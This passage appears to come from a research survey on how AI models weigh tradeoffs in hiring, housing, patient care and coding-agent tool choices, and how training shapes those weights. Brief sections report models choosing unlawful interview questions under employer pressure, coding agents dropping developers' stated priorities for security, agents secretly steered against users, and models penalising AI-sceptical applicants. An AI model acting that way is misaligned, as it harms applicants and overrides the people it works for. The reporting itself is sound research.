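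Women's names had a similar mix of effects. Gemini penalised women less for inexperience and for charging too much, and more for charging too little. These differences were less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, so they would matter only when candidates were nearly tied. Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups therefore seems too strong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with copywriters, however, women's names significantly lowered the average score.

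The weights also changed when Gemini ranked three developers at a time instead of scoring them one by one. Skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation counted for less, and names, education and past employers counted for more. A model can ignore names when it gives two similar candidates the same score, but ranking them requires some difference to put one first. Hoffmann and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. Their paper prints the same one-candidate prompt for both tasks, so it is unclear how they asked for the ranking. They also tested only one model, which is now several generations old, and haven't yet run the experiment with human recruiters.

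Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found larger average effects in a much broader study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, and the résumés explicitly stated the candidates' gender, race and disability status. The table shows the results for the 20 models trained to follow instructions, alongside those from earlier experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers.

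| Comparison | Models' choices | Employers' positive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 13% more | 4% more |
| Black compared with White candidates | 9% more | 32% fewer |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 6% fewer | 41% fewer |

A 13 per cent advantage means the models would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. The comparison with employers is rough because an employer can reject both applicants, whereas the models had to choose one.

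The weights again differed by group. The models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but also penalised them more heavily for a résumé with no work experience. An audit that checked only averages or used only strong résumés would miss these differences. Unlike the Malt study, this experiment stated each candidate's group directly, which may explain why it found larger effects than names alone produced.

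### Losing a required qualification

An employer who calls a qualification "required" probably means that other strengths cannot make up for lacking it. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether models treat required qualifications this way. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications, then removed up to three of them or added up to three preferred ones. Human experts agreed that about 80 per cent of these changes made the résumé stronger or weaker as intended. Four open-weight models judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times.

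Changes to a candidate's qualifications affected the models' scores more consistently than their shortlisting decisions. Removing three required qualifications lowered each model's average score in at least 93 per cent of the jobs. The share of jobs in which a model shortlisted the candidate less often ranged from 14 per cent for Nemotron-3-Ultra to 86 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3 lowered one software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the score to 81.2 and did not change the decision either.

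Each model also seemed to have its own pass mark. A cut-off of 53 points best matched MiniMax-M3's shortlisting decisions, compared with 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who kept a pass mark of 60 when switching models could get a very different shortlist.

The models also differed in which missing qualification mattered most. The table gives the estimated change in a score out of 100 when the résumé lacks one required qualification.

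| Missing qualification | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer: databases | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |
| Software engineer: programming interfaces | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
| Software engineer: automated testing | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Hospital manager: operational reporting | −5.0 | −11.6 | −11.4 | −14.5 |
| Hospital manager: coordinating work | −6.7 | −4.8 | −7.8 | −1.3 |
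| Hospital manager: quality and safety | −3.5 | −5.5 | −0.3 | −9.2 |

When scoring candidates for a hospital manager job, GPT-OSS-120B took off seven times as many points for a lack of experience with quality and safety as for a lack of experience in coordinating work. Nemotron-3-Ultra took off almost no points for missing safety experience. These estimates have no error margins. A small penalty also doesn't always mean that the model gives a qualification little weight, because it may have failed to detect that the qualification was missing. When Roy and colleagues asked about each qualification separately, MiniMax-M3 identified only 26 per cent of the missing required ones, compared with 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

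Order effects returned when the models compared résumés directly. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was picked most often when it came last. Scoring each candidate separately avoids this problem, but the employer then has to find a suitable pass mark for the model and the job.

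Models can also add a criterion the employer never mentioned. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models ranked candidates sceptical of AI below those who trusted it, even though the sceptical résumés were professional in tone and emphasised checking and accountability. Differences in qualifications still mattered more than attitudes to AI. An employer who wanted careful checking might prefer the sceptics, but a shortlist without explanations wouldn't show that the model had marked them down.

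### Who gets housing first

Public services also have to rank people when there isn't enough help for everyone. A city with a few places in supported housing could give them to the households at greatest risk or to those most likely to stay housed afterwards. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach vulnerability-oriented and the second outcome-oriented.

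In one study, eight models chose which household in each of ten pairs would get longer-term housing with support and which would get a place in an emergency shelter. The pairs came from an earlier experiment with 458 online participants. When the models saw only the risk that each household would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven clearly leaned towards the one at lower risk. When they saw income, disability and family size but no risk estimate, they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the better outcome in others. Repeating the same question usually gave the same answer, so random variation doesn't explain the mixture. The online participants, who had no special expertise, behaved similarly.

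The second task used confidential questionnaires from 1,584 households in St. Louis. To protect the data, Pokharel and colleagues used only two small models that they could run themselves, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40 per cent of the possible pairs of households, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. They ran the procedure twice with each model and compared the rankings with the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score that more than a thousand North American communities have used. In the table, 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

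| Households | Llama, first and second run | DeepSeek, first and second run | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the city used. The disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is harder to judge, because critics have found that the score is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. But federal policy requires communities to take vulnerability into account, so a ranking unrelated to vulnerability would not suit the city.

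Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well the rankings predicted which households had received intensive help. In pairs of single adults where only one had received it, the VI-SPDAT ranked that person higher about 69 per cent of the time, Llama about 62 per cent and DeepSeek about 52 per cent. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than chance. Caseworkers use their own judgement and can offer only what is available that week, so even a perfect measure of need would not predict their decisions well.

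A follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Rank?*, looks for circular preferences, where a model puts household A above B, B above C and C above A. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot produce such a circle, because if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. The paper tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on emergency patients. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen had the most in three of them, yet its rankings changed least from run to run. Combining thousands of contradictory judgements can therefore still produce a fairly stable list.

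### Choices about patients

Larger models are much more consistent when the choice is between two treatments. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, which may protect them. Each model answered each case ten times, and 11 of the models gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases. The physicians often disagreed with each other. In 24 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option.

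Chandak and colleagues labelled whether each option promoted or violated four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They fitted a logit model to the choices and converted its coefficients into shares totalling 100 per cent. Autonomy received 43.7 per cent for the physicians as a group, but only 6 to 13 per cent for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of the individual physicians. These shares are approximate. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the most important value changed for six of the 12 models, though mostly the same models were furthest from the physicians.

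The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option. But a patient who reads that autonomy and safety both matter still doesn't know how much autonomy the recommendation gives up for safety. Ten of the models also received a version of the prompt that didn't require a choice, and they still recommended one option in about 99 per cent of answers.

Models seem to favour equality when sharing out scarce resources, as they did when assigning paid tasks in the litmus test. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models put justice above the other values. They most often interpreted it as equal distribution, and need came up less often. That difference can decide the outcome for patients with rare diseases, because an equal share may be too little for someone who is severely ill.

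### Whose priorities count

When a model screens applicants for an employer, the employer is its principal, and the model doesn't represent the applicants' interests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected such situations and mostly studied agents that help the person they are talking to.

On a marketplace, the principal is less obvious. The prompt in the Malt study described Gemini as an expert in matching freelancers with projects, without specifying whether it should judge for the client, the freelancer or the marketplace. A penalty for having no reputation may suit a cautious client. But newcomers can earn a reputation only if somebody hires them, so a marketplace that needs new freelancers might want a smaller penalty than its clients do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar conflict in online shopping. If a platform secretly instructs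 a shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more, the agent no longer works entirely for the user.

The same paper suggests training agents to be loyal to their principal except where this would break the law. The law therefore limits which weights an employer can choose. An employer may decide how much experience matters, but US law doesn't allow a preference for applicants of a particular religion.

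Some models follow an employer's policy even when it leads them to choose unlawful interview questions. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal rules, such as "Are you pregnant?" When the prompt described only the job and its duties, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions. When the prompt added a company policy requiring interviewers to assess personal matters, 63 per cent of its choices were unlawful. The same policy raised the share among human resources professionals from 1 to 12 per cent, and nine of the models did worse than the professionals. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero. When GPT-5.4 was given a memo from an insurer that wanted applicants without existing medical conditions, only 0.6 per cent of its choices were unlawful.

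Across four kinds of company pressure, a reminder that named the relevant laws cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average share of unlawful questions from 37 to 1 per cent. Adding the text of the laws made little further difference for most models, which suggests that they already had the legal information but had prioritised the employer's wishes.

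## Choosing tools and designs for software

Coding agents are programs in which a language model reads and edits a software project. They leave people less time to reject a model's choice before it takes effect than a hiring shortlist does. When a developer types "add a database", Anthropic's agent Claude Code can choose one, install it, write the code that connects to it and commit the result to the project. Ong and Vikati (2026) write in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* that "the tool it picks is the tool that ships." The developer can still undo the choice, but this gets harder as more code depends on it.

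### What Claude Code builds with

Ong and Vikati published their study through Amplifying, a firm that researches coding agents and sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools. In February 2026, they ran Claude Code with three models on four small starter projects: a web app, a Python data service, an invoice tracker and a command-line tool. The 100 prompts covered 20 kinds of tool and never named a product. Two typical prompts were "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication". Ong and Vikati ran each prompt three times per model in every project it applied to, resetting the project each time, and collected 2,430 responses. Copies of Claude Code then identified a main pick in 2,073 of them.

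In some categories, Claude Code chose the same product almost every time. Stripe, for example, made up 91 per cent of its picks for payments. But its most common choice overall was to write the feature itself instead of using a product, which it did in 252 cases (12 per cent). It asked a clarifying question instead of choosing in 136 responses, less than 6 per cent of the total.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from July 2026, repeats the prompts with two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The table shows how often each model's pick was custom code. (Feature flags are switches that turn a feature on for some users and not others.)

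| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All picks | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error monitoring | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| User sign-in | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

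Amplifying concludes that newer models tend to build rather than buy, and that makers of simple tools now compete with the models. The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells vendors private versions of the benchmark and advice on getting models to pick their products more often. This isn't a reason to reject the counts, but the interpretation needs checking against other explanations.

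Custom code also rose as a share of all responses, from about 10 per cent in February to 20 per cent for Fable 5, so the rise does not seem to come only from how Amplifying counted, even though more of Fable 5's responses contained a clear pick. The increase is steady for caching and error monitoring, but the figure for email is about where it started.

The starter projects had almost nothing in them, and a small home-made solution often suits a small project. This could explain why custom code is common, but not why it became more common, because the older models were given the same projects. Perhaps the newer models respond more to how small a project is. If so, they should still choose an established product for a large app running on several servers, whereas models that prefer custom code regardless of project size would not. Amplifying didn't test a project like that.

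Sign-up barriers also affect which tools models choose. Fable 5 once built its own sign-in system because the commercial service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Amplifying treats this friction as the sole reason Supabase was not chosen, but checking that would require rerunning the prompt with the keys supplied. Of Fable 5's 163 custom solutions, 53 named a product that could replace them later, so some of its apparent preference for building may be a way of postponing a purchase. Claude Code may also have changed between February, when the older models ran, and June.

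Amplifying also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 248 shared prompts. Their usual answers agreed on whether to build or buy in 95 per cent of cases and on the exact tool in 80 per cent. Amplifying infers that preferences between brands are looser than the preference for building. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because two models that disagree about building or buying must also disagree about the tool. The 95 per cent agreement is still well above the level expected by chance, which would be about two-thirds for two unrelated models that each chose custom code a fifth of the time.

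### Two answers to "add caching"

A cache stores recent results so that an app doesn't have to work them out again. When asked to "add caching" to the Python data service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that several copies of an app can share. Fable 5 instead wrote a small cache in the app's memory that keeps each result for 30 seconds by default.

Fable 5's version needs no installation and no extra service to run and monitor. But if the app grows and runs as, say, four separate processes, each one has its own cache. When a user changes a record through one process, the other three can keep showing the old version for up to 30 seconds. With Redis, all four would show the change at once, but the developer has to maintain another service from the first day.

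Suppose the in-memory cache scores 9 for simplicity now and 3 for scaling later, while Redis scores 5 and 9. If w is the weight on simplicity, the in-memory cache leads by

$$4w - 6(1 - w) = 10w - 6$$

It wins when w is above 0.6. The words "add caching" don't give a value for w. A hobbyist might put it at 0.9, and a company expecting thousands of customers next month at 0.3.

Fable 5 explained its choice of memory, calling it "the right fit for a single-process deployment" and saying that Redis could replace it when the app needed more processes. All 16 of the caches it wrote itself came with a note naming Redis as the replacement. But the developer gets this explanation along with the finished code, and anyone who skips it accepts the single-process assumption without seeing it stated.

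### A different agent, a different default

Agents from different companies agree less often. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3, using 60 prompts in 12 categories and collecting 1,470 responses across five projects. The two agents' most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Claude Code wrote its own solution in 33 per cent of all cases and Codex in 28 per cent, so this tendency isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

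In one prompt, a developer asked which JavaScript runtime (the program that executes the code) to use and whether there was "something faster". In one project, Codex recommended keeping Node.js as the safest choice for compatibility, while Claude Code recommended Bun for its speed but added that the app's server would still run on Node.js. The developer had mentioned speed, but not how much risk of incompatibility they would accept to get it.

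Over all 30 responses about runtimes, Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, 63 per cent of the time, and Codex picked it 13 per cent of the time. Codex picked Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI owns, in 27 per cent of responses in its category, and Claude Code never picked it. Ong included both categories because of these acquisitions and warns that the gaps don't prove deliberate steering. Differences in documentation or training data could produce the same pattern.

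### When the project already contains an answer

Professional developers spend much of their time extending existing software, which reflects many earlier decisions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested how far an agent keeps to its defaults in such projects.

They built a small task manager in Python with six endpoints, the addresses at which a program answers requests. Three endpoints handled tasks and three handled projects, each in its own file. The agents had to add a seventh endpoint that retrieves a single task. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol, and Codex with GPT-6-sol. For each of six design decisions, the same hidden tests accepted either of two solutions.

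| Design decision | Default of all four agents | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | Number: 1 | Text: "1" |
| Field names | project_id | projectId |
| Response | Plain object | Object inside a "data" wrapper |
| Yes-or-no field | completed | is_completed |
| Task not found | Endpoint returns the error | Central handler returns the error |
| Priority labels | Look up in a table | Chain of if-statements |

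To find the defaults, Zhu and colleagues deleted all six endpoints so the agents had no examples to copy, then had each agent make each decision 15 times. For each decision, all four agents had the same default, and they chose the defaults in 359 of 360 runs. These defaults tend to be the most direct way to write the feature, with no extra conversion or wrapper.

The researchers then restored the endpoints but wrote them the opposite way. The agents now followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For priority labels, the agents had used a table in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but they never used one when every endpoint had a chain of if-statements.

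The request in this part of the experiment also told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the result partly measures obedience to a general instruction. But such instructions are common in practice. According to Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Claude Code's standing instructions tell it to mimic the existing style and use the libraries already there. In an empty project, it has no code to imitate. Most teams probably want new code to match the old, so an agent that drops its default to match existing code is often doing what they want.

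When the task files and project files followed different conventions, the agents mostly copied the task files, which were closer to the new feature. They adopted the alternative convention in 21 per cent of runs when one of the three task files used it, 49 per cent when two did and 96 per cent when all three did. They adopted it in only 4 per cent of runs when all three project files used it and no task file did.

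It also mattered which task files contained the examples. Sonnet 4.6 wrote "projectId" in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks, but never when the other two task files both contained examples. Moving two examples of text identifiers between files raised GPT-6-sol's use of such identifiers from 0 of 15 runs to all 15. The location of the examples had no clear effect on Opus 4.8. Zhu and colleagues can't explain the influence of the listing file, but the agents may have copied the most similar example, since listing tasks is the existing job most like retrieving one.

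A developer can ask for a design that differs from the existing code. Zhu and colleagues tested such requests on two of the design decisions with two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6-sol, again with all six endpoints written the opposite way. A run succeeded if the new code worked and used the design the developer wanted.

| Guidance in the request | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Code example of the new design | 38 |
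| Written rule that the new design takes priority | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

The example worked in all 30 runs with GPT-6-sol but in only 8 of 30 with Sonnet 4.6. Without a stated priority, an example is just one precedent against six others. In a separate test, the rule worked equally well when placed in the project's instruction file, which an agent loads automatically.

The main results held in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify followed the nearby code on error handling, and 355 of 417 followed it on the "data" wrapper. A written rule raised use of the wrapper from 0 to 117 of 120 runs.

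### What defaults in empty projects predict

These experiments suggest that a default measured in an empty project predicts how an agent will start a project, but is little help in predicting how it will extend one. An agent that chooses Redis for a new app may well use something else in an app that already has a cache. Even among Amplifying's small starter projects, Fable 5's top pick differed between projects in 13 of 20 categories.

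Agents working on established software also rarely choose a new tool. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents proposed to open-source projects. Almost 30 per cent of the changes imported a library, but only 1.3 per cent added one to the project's list of dependencies. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries. This variety is not strong evidence that they lack favourites, because the changes came from 1,832 projects, many of which had presumably already chosen their libraries.

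Defaults still matter in existing software if an agent wrote the first version. Later agents copy the choices that agent made in the empty project, so a preference that would have been easy to override on the first day can spread through the whole codebase. A developer can prevent this with a written rule, but only after noticing that there is a decision to make.

Zhu and colleagues studied decisions with little at stake. Whether an identifier is a number or text rarely matters much as long as the project is consistent. Their experiment doesn't show whether agents would copy an insecure or very slow design as readily.

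### Security when nobody asks for it

A developer who requests a file-upload page seldom adds that strangers shouldn't be able to read the server's private files. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a request describes only what a program should do. Each of its 307 requests has two sets of tests, one to check that the program works and one to attack it. The table shows the share of Python programs that passed every test in each set.

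| System | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 38 per cent of GPT-5's working programs also withstood every attack. One failure is enough to fail a program, but GPT-5 passed 73 per cent of the individual security tests. The software around a model also affects its results. GPT-5.4 did much better in Codex than in OpenHands, another coding agent.

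The errors suggest that these models write insecure code because they implement protections badly, not because they give security little weight. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed to block harmful input, and nine of them contained a check that missed the actual attack. The failures are also hard to explain as a tradeoff against other goals, because the tests use attacks that no developer would want to succeed.

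Optional protections show more about how models weigh criteria by default, because these protections have drawbacks. For example, limiting login attempts takes extra code and can lock out a forgetful customer. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web app in 12 sessions without specifying such details. Every app blocked attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder. None limited login attempts or sent the standard headers that enable browser protections against certain attacks, and only three rejected the password "a".

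Claude Code always installed bcrypt, a widely used package for protecting passwords, while Codex relied on functions built into the programming language. Using fewer outside packages reduces the risk from hijacked ones. But in two of its six sessions, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens, which gives a reviewer more to check. A team's preference might depend on whether it is more concerned about hijacked packages or a shortage of reviewers.

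Models sometimes put security first even when the developer has stated a different priority. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents abandoned instructions favouring convenience or efficiency, especially when the code contained comments in favour of security, but seldom abandoned instructions favouring security. The effect varied between models, and one gave up privacy for usefulness more readily than it gave up usefulness for privacy.

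An agent may overrule a developer for the sake of security and also leave out a limit on login attempts that nobody mentioned. How heavily the agent weighs security can't account for both behaviours by itself. Whether the subject comes up also seems to matter.

### Speed against maintainability

Faster code is sometimes harder to read and change. No published experiment appears to have measured how much speed a coding agent will give up to make code easier to maintain. Saebo and colleagues list the conflict between readability and performance among those they did not test.

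The nearest evidence comes from *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which presented 13 models with about 3,000 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect: comments, division into functions, readability, or how fast running time and memory use grow with the input. Because the pairs didn't set a faster program against a clearer one, the models' choices can't show how they weigh speed against clarity.

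Even these simpler preferences were unstable. GPT-5 mini chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched them. Its choices agreed only 25 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its original choice in 35 per cent of cases when the order of the options changed.

Mokhova and colleagues also examined 20 pairs of programs that differed in efficiency and on which at least one human expert disagreed with GPT-5 mini. The model sometimes chose the less efficient program because it looked simpler. Because the researchers selected the pairs for disagreement, the sample doesn't show how often this happens.

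*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, in real projects, comments made up 7.6 per cent of the added code in Claude Code's median change, while the median change by Codex or by a human had none. Claude Code's code was also more deeply nested, which can make it harder to follow. But these differences are hard to interpret because Claude Code's changes were much larger, so the agents were not doing comparable work.

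*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that code written by agents can affect later maintenance. That is a reason to check the code, but it doesn't show how much weight agents give to maintainability by default. An agent may write code that is hard to maintain because it put speed first, or because it tried to write clean code and failed.

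## Where default weights come from in training

A model's default weights, such as how much safety counts against cost, emerge from training rather than from numbers developers enter. Training usually begins with a huge body of text (pretraining). Developers then add example answers (fine-tuning) and comparisons between answers (preference training), and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a grader scores them.

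Any of these stages could make a model favour the safer vendor or the cheaper one. To identify which stage is responsible, researchers have to change one, keep the others the same and measure the model's choices again. Because they have rarely done this for tradeoffs like cost against safety, much of the evidence comes from other behaviour, such as which brands a model recommends or how kindly it criticises a cake.

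### Pretraining: common recommendations become likely answers

Pretraining adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to the way each passage of text actually continues. The model predicts best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 per cent of the writers who discuss caching recommend Redis, the model should give Redis a probability of about 0.7. When run with little randomness, however, the model will recommend Redis nearly every time, rather than 70 per cent of the time. Those writers may have run large websites and cared about scaling, and the model can learn their recommendation without the circumstances that justified it.

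Ong considers training data the biggest influence on which tools coding agents choose. The standing instructions of Claude Code and Codex name no frameworks, and rewording a request left the choice unchanged about 76 per cent of the time. All 29 of Opus 4.6's database library picks were Drizzle, a newer library, which Ong attributes to how much developers now write about it. But later training could also produce such stable choices, and how often products appear in text doesn't readily explain why newer Claude models write more custom code.

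Researchers can count how often a name appears in a model's training data if the developer publishes that data, as the makers of the OLMo models do. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo's judgments of the popularity of people, places and organisations correlate more closely with their frequency in that data than with their popularity on Wikipedia, though this correlation doesn't establish that the frequency causes the judgments.

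*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from experiments that varied the training data. The researchers trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with synthetic comparisons, then asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country mentioned more often in the text. This tendency became much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, so frequency was at least partly responsible.

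The next phase depended on how many synthetic comparisons the data contained. With none, or with 0.01 per cent, the models ended up choosing by position in the question. With 0.1 per cent they chose by position for a while before they began to answer correctly, and with 1 per cent they skipped that phase. Models may therefore choose by position when they haven't learned how to compare the options. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, about 200 times the size of the small ones.

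Brazil is larger than France regardless of anyone's priorities, so this experiment is only an analogy for tradeoffs, where the answer depends on priorities. Nobody appears to have varied how often pretraining text puts safety before cost and then measured the effect on a model's choices.

Models don't always recommend the most frequently mentioned product. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) gave unfinished sentences to the pretrained model that Tulu 3 was built on. It completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 samples, but "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. Pretraining had already linked Firefox to advice. A default can therefore reflect the priorities of people who write recommendations, who may care more about privacy, for example, than most people who use a browser.

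### Fine-tuning: examples teach a weighting and a habit

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers and train it to make those answers more probable. Suppose many of the requests ask for a choice between vendors without stating any priorities, and the answers usually name the safer one. The model learns to favour safety. If the answers also recommend a vendor without asking about the buyer's priorities, the model learns to do that too. Developers could teach the same preference for safety while training the model to state its assumption that the buyer values safety most, or to ask about the budget first.

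*Self-Interpretability* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that examples can teach a model a weighting. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices that followed particular weights for the options' attributes, and the models adopted those weights. Fine-tuning is therefore the training stage with the best causal evidence that it shapes tradeoffs like cost against safety. But the researchers chose the weights for the experiment, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning data gave today's models their default weights.

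In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured opinions instead of tradeoffs. They fine-tuned the same base models on one of two ordinary datasets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). Then they asked the models questions such as whether a country should stop immigration.

Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and made supportive answers 15 points more likely. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. People mainly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. Noncommittal examples that teach a model to withhold an opinion can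 probably also teach it to withhold a verdict.

### Preference training: many raters, one score

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score u. The scores are supposed to predict the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the hotel study's logit model without the term for position:

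$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

The formula allows only one score per answer, even if some raters care most about cost and others about safety. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, including the rater's priorities. They proved that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each answer beats each of the others.

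Suppose raters compare three answers, each recommending a different child car seat. Seat A is the cheapest and least safe. Seat B costs more and is the safest. Seat C costs the most and is slightly less safe than B. Of the raters, 55 per cent care most about cost and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 45 per cent care most about safety and rank them B, C, A.

| Seat | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
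|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | **1.45** |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Seat B wins, although most raters prefer A to B. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these figures predict that B will beat A 63 per cent of the time, but it does so 45 per cent of the time.

Seat B dominates seat C, so nobody should buy C. Yet including C makes B the winner, whereas A would win by 55 to 45 without it. A model could thus learn to favour safety by default because of the poor alternatives that happened to be in the data, even though most raters put cost first.

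The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so Borda count describes it only approximately.

Comparisons also don't record how much a rater cares. In the car seat example, a rater who slightly prefers the cheaper seat counts as much as one who would pay almost anything for the safer one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. They also proved that no method using only comparisons can always identify the answer with the greatest average benefit.

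They also tested a real tradeoff, using data from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the pairs of replies on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had each model score pairs of replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness gave the harmful reply the higher score in 52 per cent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4 per cent and the one trained on both in 25 per cent.

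The mix of comparisons changes how a reward model trades helpfulness against harm. This evidence is causal, but the experiment didn't train a chatbot with the reward model. Extending the result to the price and safety of products is reasoning by analogy.

### What the raters' choices contain

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features of answers that predict raters' choices, after controlling for length. In the Anthropic data, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14. In the Community Alignment data, raters were practically indifferent to whether an answer said that the best choice depends on the person. Training on that data does little to teach a model to mention that a request leaves the weights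 unstated.

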